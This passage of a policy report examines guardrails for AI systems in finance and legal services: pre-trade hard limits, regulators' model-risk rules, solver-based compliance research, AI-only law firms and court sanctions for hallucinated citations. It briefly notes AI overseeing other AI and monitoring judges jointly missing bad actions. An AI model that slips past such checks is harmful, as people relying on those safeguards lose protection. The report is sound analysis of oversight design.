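For stock orders, US regulators already require the kind of monitor described earlier. The SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, adopted in 2010, requires a broker with access to an exchange to have automatic checks that act before an order reaches the market. These checks must be reasonably designed to reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, and orders that look erroneous because of their price or size or because they are duplicates. The broker must generally have direct and exclusive control of these checks, and its chief executive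 must certify them every year.

Like a tool call, an order consists of fields that a program can check. Suppose a customer has a $1 million limit and $950,000 of open orders. A new order for 1,000 shares at $60 would bring the total to $1.01 million, so the program rejects it, whether or not a language model wrote it.

The rule's first enforcement case shows how such a limit can fail. On 1 August 2012, a faulty software update at the broker Knight Capital left old code running on one of its servers. In 45 minutes, Knight's system sent more than 4 million orders while trying to fill 212 from customers, and the firm lost over $460 million. Knight had set capital limits but had not linked them to the account where the unwanted positions built up. The SEC fined Knight $12 million.

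A British case shows the difference between a block and a warning. In May 2022, a trader at Citigroup in London meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order for $444 billion. A pop-up listed 711 warnings, but the trader could dismiss it without scrolling through them all. The firm's controls blocked $255 billion of the order. The rest went to a trading algorithm, which sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled. UK regulators fined the firm £61.6 million in 2024 and noted that it had no hard block to reject the whole order.

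The market access rule's approach does not work for advice in free text, because a sentence such as "you could afford to take more risk with your pension" has no price or quantity to compare with a limit. The harm depends on the customer's circumstances and on what she does next. She may also act on the advice through another company, where the bank cannot monitor the trade. The bank can require the assistant to put every transaction it proposes into a form with limits, but it will still need fallible checks on the rest of the conversation.

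### How financial assistants have failed customers

In March 2024, a *Washington Post* columnist tested the AI assistants in two US tax programs, TurboTax and H&R Block. The TurboTax assistant gave wrong or irrelevant answers to more than half of 16 questions, and the H&R Block assistant was unhelpful on more than 30%. Newer models would probably do better, but two established firms had still released assistants that failed on ordinary questions.

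In November 2025, the British consumer group Which? asked general-purpose chatbots how to invest an annual ISA allowance of £25,000. The actual allowance for these tax-free savings accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Copilot missed the mistake, so someone who followed their answers could have paid in too much. A rule layer could easily catch this error by comparing the two numbers, provided that the software recognises £25,000 as a claim about the allowance.

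In July 2025, Commonwealth Bank of Australia said it would cut 45 jobs after introducing a voice bot for customer calls. The staff union said call volumes were rising, and in August the bank apologised and reversed the cuts. A guardrail can stop a bot from giving a forbidden answer, but customers still need somebody to talk to when the bot can't solve their problem.

### Canada, the UK and Singapore

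Canada's Guideline E-23 is broader than the US guidance. Its final version, from September 2025, takes effect on 1 May 2027. Its definition of a model includes AI and methods based on expert judgement, so it could cover both the bank's language model and some of its rules. It calls for reviewers independent of the developers to assess models, with more scrutiny for riskier ones, and it treats the ability to explain a model's output as part of managing its risk.

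In the UK, the Prudential Regulation Authority's statement SS1/23 has applied since May 2024 to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital. Under it, these banks should consider extending relevant controls to complex deterministic rules that materially affect business decisions, even if they are not models. The statement also treats difficulty in explaining an AI model as part of the model's complexity. A blog post, *Agent Risk Management*, notes that SS1/23 is not a framework for agents, though independent validation is one of its five principles. The Financial Conduct Authority, which supervises how firms treat customers, relies on existing rules instead of writing special ones for AI. Its Consumer Duty requires firms to monitor customers' outcomes, which could reveal disparities that no check on a single answer can detect.

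Validating agents this way may not be practical. *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), an online digest from Shaping Tomorrow, reports that participants at Bank of England roundtables in February 2026 said traditional validation "wouldn't be sustainable" as agents multiply. Firms there wanted more emphasis on testing, monitoring and guardrails around outcomes. The digest also reports that some members of IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, are experimenting with AI that oversees other AI. Yang's finding that two judges often miss the same bad actions is a reason to be cautious about that approach.

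The Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed guidelines on AI risk in November 2025. They would cover generative AI and agents at all financial institutions, and base the strength of controls on a system's impact, its complexity and how much the firm relies on it. They also include testing before use and explanations suited to the risk. The proposal allowed a 12-month transition after the final version, so a firm should check the final text and its start date.

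A bank that operates in all four countries can't rely on the US exclusion to skip validating its rule layer. If it lends to individuals in the EU, it also has to consider the AI Act, which treats most systems that assess their creditworthiness as high-risk.

### VERAFI: formal rules as advice to a model

Researchers have also tried to build financial rules into the systems themselves. *VERAFI* (Akinfaderin and Subramanian, 2026) describes an AWS system that answers questions about company filings. It retrieves 15 passages, reranks them and gives the best three to Claude Sonnet 4, which can also use a calculator, run code and search the web.

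AWS's Automated Reasoning checks turned accounting and regulatory requirements into more than 80 formal rules. VERAFI puts these rules into the model's prompt. Although its name stands for "Verified Agentic Financial Intelligence", no solver checks the answer, so the model can ignore the rules. VeriFin, by contrast, uses a solver to decide whether to approve a figure.

A definition in the prompt can still help. One of VERAFI's rules defines return on assets as net income divided by average total assets. If a company earns $10 million in a year while its assets grow from $80 million to $120 million, its return on assets is 10% under this definition, but 8.3% if income is divided by year-end assets. Under another rule, an answer uses the most authoritative source if its data come from an SEC filing, but satisfying that rule doesn't show that the model copied the right number.

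| Setup | Answers judged factually correct |
|---|---|
| Retrieval by embedding | 33.3% |
| With reranking | 52.4% |
| With the agent, its tools and web search | 90.4% |
| With the rules in the prompt as well | 94.7% |

Most of the gain came from the agent and its tools. Akinfaderin and Subramanian attribute the last 4.3 points to the rules, but they tested filings from only four companies and do not state the number of questions. Most of the retrieval scores are multiples of 1/21, which suggests about 21 questions, so 4.3 points would be about one question. The difference could easily be chance or an error by the language model that graded the answers.

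### A solver for enforcement cases

*Neuro-Symbolic Compliance* (Hsia, Yu and Jiang, 2026) applies a solver to 87 penalty cases from Taiwan's Financial Supervisory Commission. A language model first translates the relevant law and facts into constraints. The solver then checks whether the law and facts together contradict the assumption that no penalty is due. If they do, the system reports a violation.

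In one case, an insurer's capital was 111% of its risk-based requirement. The law, as the system encoded it, puts a ratio from 50% up to 150% in level 3. An insurer at that level must carry out an improvement plan, remove the responsible managers and get approval for certain dealings in assets. This insurer had submitted a plan but not carried it out, so the solver correctly found a violation.

The system also searches for the smallest change to the facts that would remove the penalty. For this insurer, the only change it proposed was that the company carry out its plan. But the encoded facts did not mention the managers or the approval. The solver can set missing facts to any value, so it could treat both requirements as met. An insurer that followed the proposal might still be breaking the law.

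"Smallest" is also misleading, because every changed fact has the same weight by default. Raising the insurer's capital to 200% of the requirement would change one fact too, so the solver would treat it as no harder than carrying out the plan. A compliance department would have to weight each fact by how hard it is to change and decide which ones a company can change at all.

The model's first translation was reportedly correct in 75 of 87 cases (86.2%). Every case was a known violation, and if the solver found no violation, the system rewrote the constraints until the solver found one. The test therefore can't show how often the system would flag a law-abiding firm.

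In a second test, the solver scored 100% at deciding whether a penalty could be removed, while a language model alone scored 33.3%. The solver's score was guaranteed because its own answers were used as the answer key. The language model wrongly declared 50 of 63 fixable cases impossible to fix, which is a good reason to leave the search for a fix to a solver once someone has checked the constraints.

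Hsia and colleagues also report that the solver took 0.021 seconds to list a case's violations, compared with 7 seconds for the language model. However, writing the constraints took about 37 seconds, so the combined method is slower for a new case and saves time only when the bank uses the same constraints repeatedly.

### Whether to govern the use instead

Some financial tasks have no formal rule for deciding whether an answer is right. Dhar and Sedoc (2026), in *The Solution to AI's Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, discuss one such task, valuing shares. They built DBOT, a group of agents that imitates the methods of the finance professor Aswath Damodaran. Damodaran gives the same valuation when asked again without new information, but DBOT may not. About two-thirds of its valuations fall within roughly 7% of their average.

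Dhar and Sedoc conclude that hard guarantees from the technology are practically impossible. They want regulators to govern each use of AI instead, by setting boundaries and requiring firms to specify how much the results vary. They argue that a 7% spread may be acceptable for valuations, but they would trust the system much less if the spread were 30%.

Disclosing the spread would help customers. Suppose DBOT's valuations of a stock follow a bell curve with an average of $100 and a standard deviation of $7. The stock trades at $95, and the bank's assistant recommends it if a valuation is at least $104.50, which is 10% above that price. The assistant would recommend the stock in about 26% of runs, and two customers who asked separately would get opposite advice 38% of the time. If the bank averaged 49 independent runs, the standard deviation would fall to $1 and the assistant would almost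 never recommend the stock.

Averaging does not remove an error that all the runs share, and a small spread does not show that a valuation is right. DBOT struggled to justify a price above $100 for SpaceX shares, which the company had offered at $135. That gap is far larger than 7%, and the spread does not indicate whether DBOT or the market was wrong. A regulator would also need evidence of accuracy, such as how past valuations compared with later results.

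A firm that runs its own model can eliminate the variation, since Thinking Machines got identical answers by fixing the order of addition. Dhar and Sedoc trace the variation to the design of language models and say nobody can eliminate it entirely, which is more realistic for firms that rely on a vendor's changing models. Dhar and Sedoc found that a new OpenAI model was more pessimistic about financial markets than the previous one, so such a firm would have to measure both the average and the spread of the answers again after each update.

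When an action has clear limits, a regulator can govern how a technology is used and require guarantees at the same time. The market access rule does this by requiring a hard limit on a use of technology. A regulator could also require an exact cap on transfers by the bank's assistant and a measured spread for its valuations.

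## Getting a guarded system accepted in legal services

Courts and professional regulators decide who may practise law, and they hold that person or firm responsible for the work, whatever software helped produce it. No regulator has to approve a legal research tool before a lawyer uses it. In the US, each state's highest court controls the admission and discipline of lawyers, and any judge can sanction a lawyer for a false statement in a filing. In England and Wales, the Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA) regulates solicitors and their firms. A vendor's proof about its guardrail may help a lawyer check a document, but the lawyer is still responsible for the document.

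This approach faced a new test when a company asked to run a law firm whose whole service was software.

### How the SRA authorised Garfield.Law

In May 2025, the SRA announced that it had authorised Garfield.Law, the first firm in England and Wales to provide regulated legal services purely through AI. Philip Young, a commercial litigator, and Daniel Long, a quantum physicist, founded it to help businesses recover unpaid debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court. A lawyer can cost more than a debt of this size is worth.

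Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm* describes Garfield as a hybrid of AI and an expert system, an older kind of program that applies rules written by specialists. Garfield's rules follow the court's procedure. The user uploads the unpaid invoice and any contract. Garfield checks whether the deadline for suing has passed, advises whether there is a claim, and uses company records to see if the debtor is solvent. It then drafts a polite reminder for £2 or a formal letter before action for £7.50. If the debtor replies, Garfield drafts a response. It can also issue a claim and prepare the trial documents.

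Approval took eight months. The SRA sought reassurance about quality checks, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, and it described several safeguards in its announcement.

Garfield cannot propose case law, which the SRA calls a high-risk area for language models. A ban on all case law is much easier to enforce than a ban on wrong citations, because a program can search a draft for the standard forms of case names and references. The ban is close to a sound guard against invented cases. It also stops Garfield from citing a precedent that would help its client, though a dispute over an invoice usually depends on facts. The ban doesn't prevent mistakes about legislation or procedure.

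The client must approve every step. Her approval is a good check on the facts, since she knows what she delivered and when, but most clients can't judge whether a claim rests on the right legal ground.

Named solicitors are accountable for the firm's standards, including all the system's outputs and anything that goes wrong. The firm must also carry insurance. Young told the Law Gazette that at launch he was checking every output himself, and that he planned to move to risk-based sampling once he was confident in the system. Utah's draft law on clinical AI would not count sampling as meaningful review. In its announcement, the SRA requires supervision and monitoring, with closer oversight at first, but does not specify what share of documents a person must read.

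### What has happened to Garfield since

Users have started more than 600 claims on Garfield, and the company says it has recovered or resolved over £500,000 for them (Legal Futures' *First court case win for AI-powered law firm*). Garfield won its first trial on 14 May 2026. Tamires Camal Taquidir, a freelance consultant, was owed £7,000 in fees. She used Garfield to write the claim, respond to a counterclaim, draft four witness statements and prepare the trial documents. A human barrister then argued the case for three hours, and the judge awarded her the full sum.

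The win shows that Garfield's documents can survive scrutiny by an opponent's lawyers and a judge. But it is one case, chosen because it succeeded. It also depended on what two people had agreed orally, and the barrister's work mattered a great deal there. The company's totals measure demand, not accuracy. Even if someone had checked 600 randomly chosen claims and found no serious errors, the upper limit on the rate of serious errors would be about 0.5%.

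Many debt claims also get no scrutiny from the other side. If a defendant doesn't respond in time, the claimant can ask for judgment in default, usually without a hearing. A mistake in such a claim may end up in a court order without any lawyer having read the claim. Garfield's solicitors should sample these cases most heavily.

### Sanctions for invented citations

The SRA's caution about case law reflects what has happened in courts. The researcher Damien Charlotin keeps the main public database of decisions about AI-hallucinated material. On 10 October 2026, it listed 2,184 decisions, 1,492 of them from the US, according to Vaquill, a company that sells legal data. Lawyers were involved in 587 of the US decisions, and people representing themselves in 885. The number involving lawyers rose from 14 in 2024 to 207 in 2025 and 361 in roughly the first nine months of 2026.

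Of the 587 entries, 116 record a professional sanction, and some record only a warning. The entries can't be used to calculate an error rate, because nobody knows how many AI-assisted filings have no errors or have unnoticed errors.

The British figures are smaller. A tracker kept by the barrister Matthew Lee reached 100 suspected and confirmed cases in October (Lee, 2026, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*). According to the Law Gazette, the SRA received 42 reports of AI-related wrongdoing between July 2025 and July 2026.

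Several US decisions from 2026 show that judges punish lawyers for what they do after an error as well as for the error itself. In *Fletcher v. Experian*, a federal appeals court ordered a lawyer to pay $2,500 and wrote that it would probably have been more lenient if she had been more forthcoming. In *Lnu v. Blanche*, another appeals court fined lawyers $2,500 each and suspended them from practicing before it for six months. It also told lawyers who discover an error to alert the court and the other side immediately and disclose the source of the error.

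The largest US penalty involving a lawyer, about $110,000, came in *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*. Someone had deleted the fake cases from a filing but left the statements of law they were meant to support, which the judge called a cover-up.

A citation guardrail that removed every citation it couldn't find and passed the rest of the draft would automatically produce the kind of document that the judge condemned in that ruling, and the reader would lose the clue that something was wrong. The Stanford researchers suspected Westlaw's tool of a similar fault with overruled cases. The guardrail should instead stop the draft and highlight the whole sentence containing the citation, so that a lawyer can check whether the legal point is true.

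### Firms that had a tool or a procedure

A specialist legal product does not remove the risk of errors. In *United States v. Farris*, decided in April 2026, counsel admitted using CoCounsel, Westlaw's assistant. Vaquill reports that the appeals court warned that even a reputable legal supplier's product can produce such errors. Vaquill counts only 117 US decisions involving a lawyer that name the tool used, and about 30 to 40 of those name a product sold to lawyers. A policy that bans only ChatGPT would miss those products. It would also miss AI-generated answers in internet search results. In November, a senior Crown prosecutor was found to have cited an invented case to the High Court, apparently after a search returned such an answer, according to a *Guardian* report quoted in *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026).

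In April 2026, the New York firm Sullivan & Cromwell filed an emergency bankruptcy motion with about 42 inaccuracies, although it had AI policies, compulsory training and a review process. The firm told the judge that its staff had not followed the AI policy and that its review had missed the errors. Opposing lawyers found the errors (Global Legal Post's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologises for AI hallucinations in letter to US court*). The motion contained invented cases and misquoted authorities, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Sullivan & Cromwell apologizes to US bankruptcy judge for AI‑generated errors*.

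Two British cases involved similar faults. A barrister in a $21 million dispute between Nigerian oil companies relied on a ruling that an AI had made up and attributed to a senior judge (Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026)). A London court reprimanded the firm Pinsent Masons for AI-drafted letters that twice misquoted insolvency legislation, according to Canadian Lawyer's *A British AI law firm just won a court case* (2026).

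| Case | Error | Check that would have caught it |
|---|---|---|
| Sullivan & Cromwell | Invented cases | Look up each citation in a case database |
| Sullivan & Cromwell | Misquoted authorities | Compare each quotation with the source, word for word |
| Nigerian oil dispute | Invented ruling | Look up the citation |
| Pinsent Masons | Misquoted legislation | Compare the quotation with the official text |
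| *Couvrette*, after the deletions | Legal statements left without real support | A lawyer researches the point again |

A program could have done every check in the table except the last. The weak point in Sullivan & Cromwell's procedure was that it depended on busy people choosing to follow it. A firm can turn the procedure into a monitor by setting its filing software to block any document until the lookup and the comparison have run.

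The table probably makes automatic checks look more useful than they are, because invented cases are the easiest errors for an opponent to prove. Demir's figures show that misuse of real authorities is also common, and a lookup would not catch it. Small error rates also add up over a long filing. If an assistant misdescribes 1% of the cases it cites, and the errors are independent, a brief with 40 citations has a 33% chance of misdescribing at least one case.

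Citation checks don't cover evidence either. Bot Mutiny describes an assault case in which an English police officer gave Copilot a transcript of interviews with the victim's mother and asked it for a statement that would make a judge weep. The Court of Appeal said that no officer should ever prepare a witness statement this way. Such a statement may contain no citations to check, and only the witness can confirm that it is her own account.

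### What lawyers have to verify

The American Bar Association (ABA) writes model rules of conduct that most US states have adopted in some form. Its Formal Opinion 512, from July 2024, applies them to generative AI. The ABA can't discipline anyone, but state authorities often follow its opinions.

Under the opinion, lawyers must understand a tool's abilities and limits. They need a client's informed consent before entering confidential information into a tool that learns from its users' data. They can charge only for the time they actually spend. Managers must set clear policies on permitted uses and supervise the people who use the tools.

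How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. If she has tested a tool on a sample of contracts and found its summaries accurate, she may not have to read every contract in a larger set. The ABA thus accepts evidence from a sample in place of complete reading, but it doesn't specify a sample size. A lawyer who checked 30 summaries and found no mistakes could rule out only error rates above about 10%.

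The opinion is stricter about court filings. Before submitting anything, lawyers must review the tool's output, including its analysis and citations, and correct any misstatements of law or fact and any misleading arguments. They must also add any controlling authority the tool left out, which they can't find just by verifying the citations it included.

In August 2026, the SRA set a similar standard in its warning notice *Misuse of AI*. Under it, solicitors should be sure that every case they cite is genuine and relevant, has a verifiable citation and advances their argument. A program can determine whether the case exists and the citation is correct, but a person has to read the case to judge whether it is relevant and advances the argument. The SRA doesn't prescribe a method, so a firm may automate the first two checks, but relying on AI output is no defence if a citation turns out to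 be false.

The notice also limits how a firm can build its checks, because client information should go into an AI system only if contracts, technology and internal procedures protect it. A lookup needs only the citation, but a learned checker also needs the surrounding argument, which may reveal the client's position. A firm that sends drafts to an outside checker therefore has to examine that service as carefully as the one that wrote them.

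### Whether an automatic check can replace reading

Courts have different requirements for filings. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies that, after reasonable inquiry, its legal arguments are supported by existing law or by a serious argument for changing it. This applies whether or not the lawyer used AI. The Fifth Circuit, the appeals court that decided *Fletcher*, considered requiring an AI certificate as well but decided against it.

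Other courts have added requirements. In 2023, Brantley Starr, a federal judge in Texas, ordered lawyers to certify either that they had not used generative AI or that "a human being" would check its text against printed reports or traditional databases. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that one US state amended its rules in 2026 to require that filings include a verification that the authorities "exist and are accurately cited". A program could do much of that checking.

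Ontario's rule comes closest to accepting a database match as proof of authenticity. Since December 2024, whoever signs a written argument must certify that they are satisfied every authority in it is authentic. The rule presumes a decision authentic if it appears on a court's website, on the free legal database CanLII or with a commercial publisher, unless evidence shows otherwise. Software can check for such a match exactly. But the presumption covers only authenticity, so it does not protect a lawyer who cites a real case for the wrong point.

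None of these courts or professional bodies accepts an automatic check in place of a lawyer's judgement that the cited authorities support the argument. The practical use of a check is to catch nonexistent cases so that the lawyer has more time to read the real ones.

### Services with no lawyer between the software and the client

A system that serves the public directly faces an earlier obstacle, because every US state restricts the practice of law to licensed people, and in some states breaking the rule is a crime. Definitions vary, but a common test is whether someone applies the law to a particular person's situation. Selling a book about wills is lawful almost everywhere, but telling a customer which clause her will needs may not be.

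England restricts legal services less. Anyone may give general legal advice, although immigration advice has its own restrictions. The law reserves a few activities, including the conduct of litigation, for authorised people. Garfield needed authorisation because it issues court claims.

US courts and legislatures were deciding how these rules apply to software long before language models. A document assembler asks the customer questions and uses fixed rules to select clauses and fill in a form. In 1999, a federal judge banned the sale of one such program, Quicken Family Lawyer, in Texas, ruling that it engaged in the unauthorised practice of law. The state legislature soon exempted software that clearly states it is no substitute for a lawyer's advice, and an appeals court lifted the ban. In 2011, a federal judge in Missouri let a case against the online service LegalZoom go to trial because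 it prepared documents from customers' answers instead of only selling blank forms. The parties then settled.

Since 2016, North Carolina has allowed companies to sell documents generated from a customer's answers if, among other conditions, a lawyer licensed in the state has reviewed every template, including every part that could appear in the finished document. Software that assembles documents from fixed clauses can meet this condition because a lawyer can read every clause in advance, but a language model that writes freely can't. A system that includes a model could meet it if the model only helped the customer answer the questions and the software then inserted approved clauses, although the model might still misunderstand an answer and trigger the wrong clause.

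The English firm LawFairy divides the work in much the same way. The SRA authorised it in February 2026 to assess whether people qualify for British visas, settlement or nationality. Its founder, Raj Panasar, wrote the immigration rules as code, so the same facts always give the same result. Generative AI supports the interface but doesn't decide the legal conclusions, according to Rose's *First satisfied client for groundbreaking technology-only law firm* (2026). Panasar told Legal Futures that the key moment with the SRA came when its staff understood that the rules were built into the system and each decision was auditable (*Non-AI technology-only law firm authorised by SRA*, Legal Futures). Insurers reacted the same way.

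He also said that the system needs no ongoing supervision, because immigration lawyers and others had tested it thousands of times. That is plausible when the system applies a fixed rule to given facts. It is less plausible for the translated rules, which have to be updated when the law changes, or when an applicant misreads a question. LawFairy's first successful client was a Swiss man whose adviser had prepared his application in the wrong visa category. The software found the right category for £149, and a solicitor then found further problems before the application succeeded. In this one case, reported by the firm itself, the software answered the question that had a definite answer, and a solicitor handled the rest.

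US companies have fewer ways to get permission. In 2020, Utah's Supreme Court opened a legal sandbox, where approved providers can offer services that the ordinary rules forbid while reporting data on complaints and harm. Companies could apply to offer software services with no lawyer involved, but the sandbox treated these as high-risk. This programme is separate from the state office behind the prescription pilots. Since 2021, Arizona has licensed law firms owned by people who are not lawyers, but each firm must have a lawyer responsible for compliance, so the change affects who can own a firm more than what software can do on its own.

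Thomas (2026) reports in *Future of law* that the SRA's willingness to authorise such firms has no close parallel elsewhere. An official of the International Bar Association's technology committee told her that the SRA permits AI-led delivery only in "narrow, standardised areas of law".

### Whether strict limits protect clients

One argument for strict limits is that clients can't judge legal work. Someone who receives a confident but wrong letter may learn of the mistake only after a deadline has passed and it is too late to save the claim. Licensing, unlike advertising alone, gives that person a solicitor to complain about and an insurer who can pay compensation. The US Federal Trade Commission alleged that DoNotPay, which had sold a "robot lawyer", had never tested whether its service worked as well as a human lawyer. An order finalised in 2025 required the company to pay $193,000.

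Limits also protect people who did not choose to use the software. A debtor, for example, may receive a claim that a system drafted for a few pounds, and she may have no lawyer either.

The opposing argument is that most people with a legal problem don't have a choice between software and a lawyer. In 2022, the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the US, estimated that low-income Americans get no help, or too little, with 92% of their substantial civil legal problems. According to Young, Taquidir could not have afforded lawyers for her £7,000 claim.

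Charlotin's database strengthens this argument. People representing themselves account for 59% of its US entries, and they can use a general chatbot whatever the licensing rules are. Strict limits on legal services can therefore keep a narrow, supervised system off the market while leaving the same people with an unsupervised chatbot. The figure doesn't show that the narrow system would serve them better, and neither Garfield nor LawFairy has published results comparing its clients with similar people who used a chatbot or no tool at all.

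On balance, the evidence favours licensing narrow services over banning them, with limits that depend on how much harm an error could do. A mistaken reminder about an unpaid invoice can do little harm, and the sender can correct it the next day. A visa refusal or a missed deadline can be permanent, so a system that handles such matters should have auditable rules and a lawyer available before the irreversible step. Regulators could also require a comparison of users' outcomes with those of people who had no such service, which neither Utah's prescription pilots nor the SRA's approvals have yet produced.
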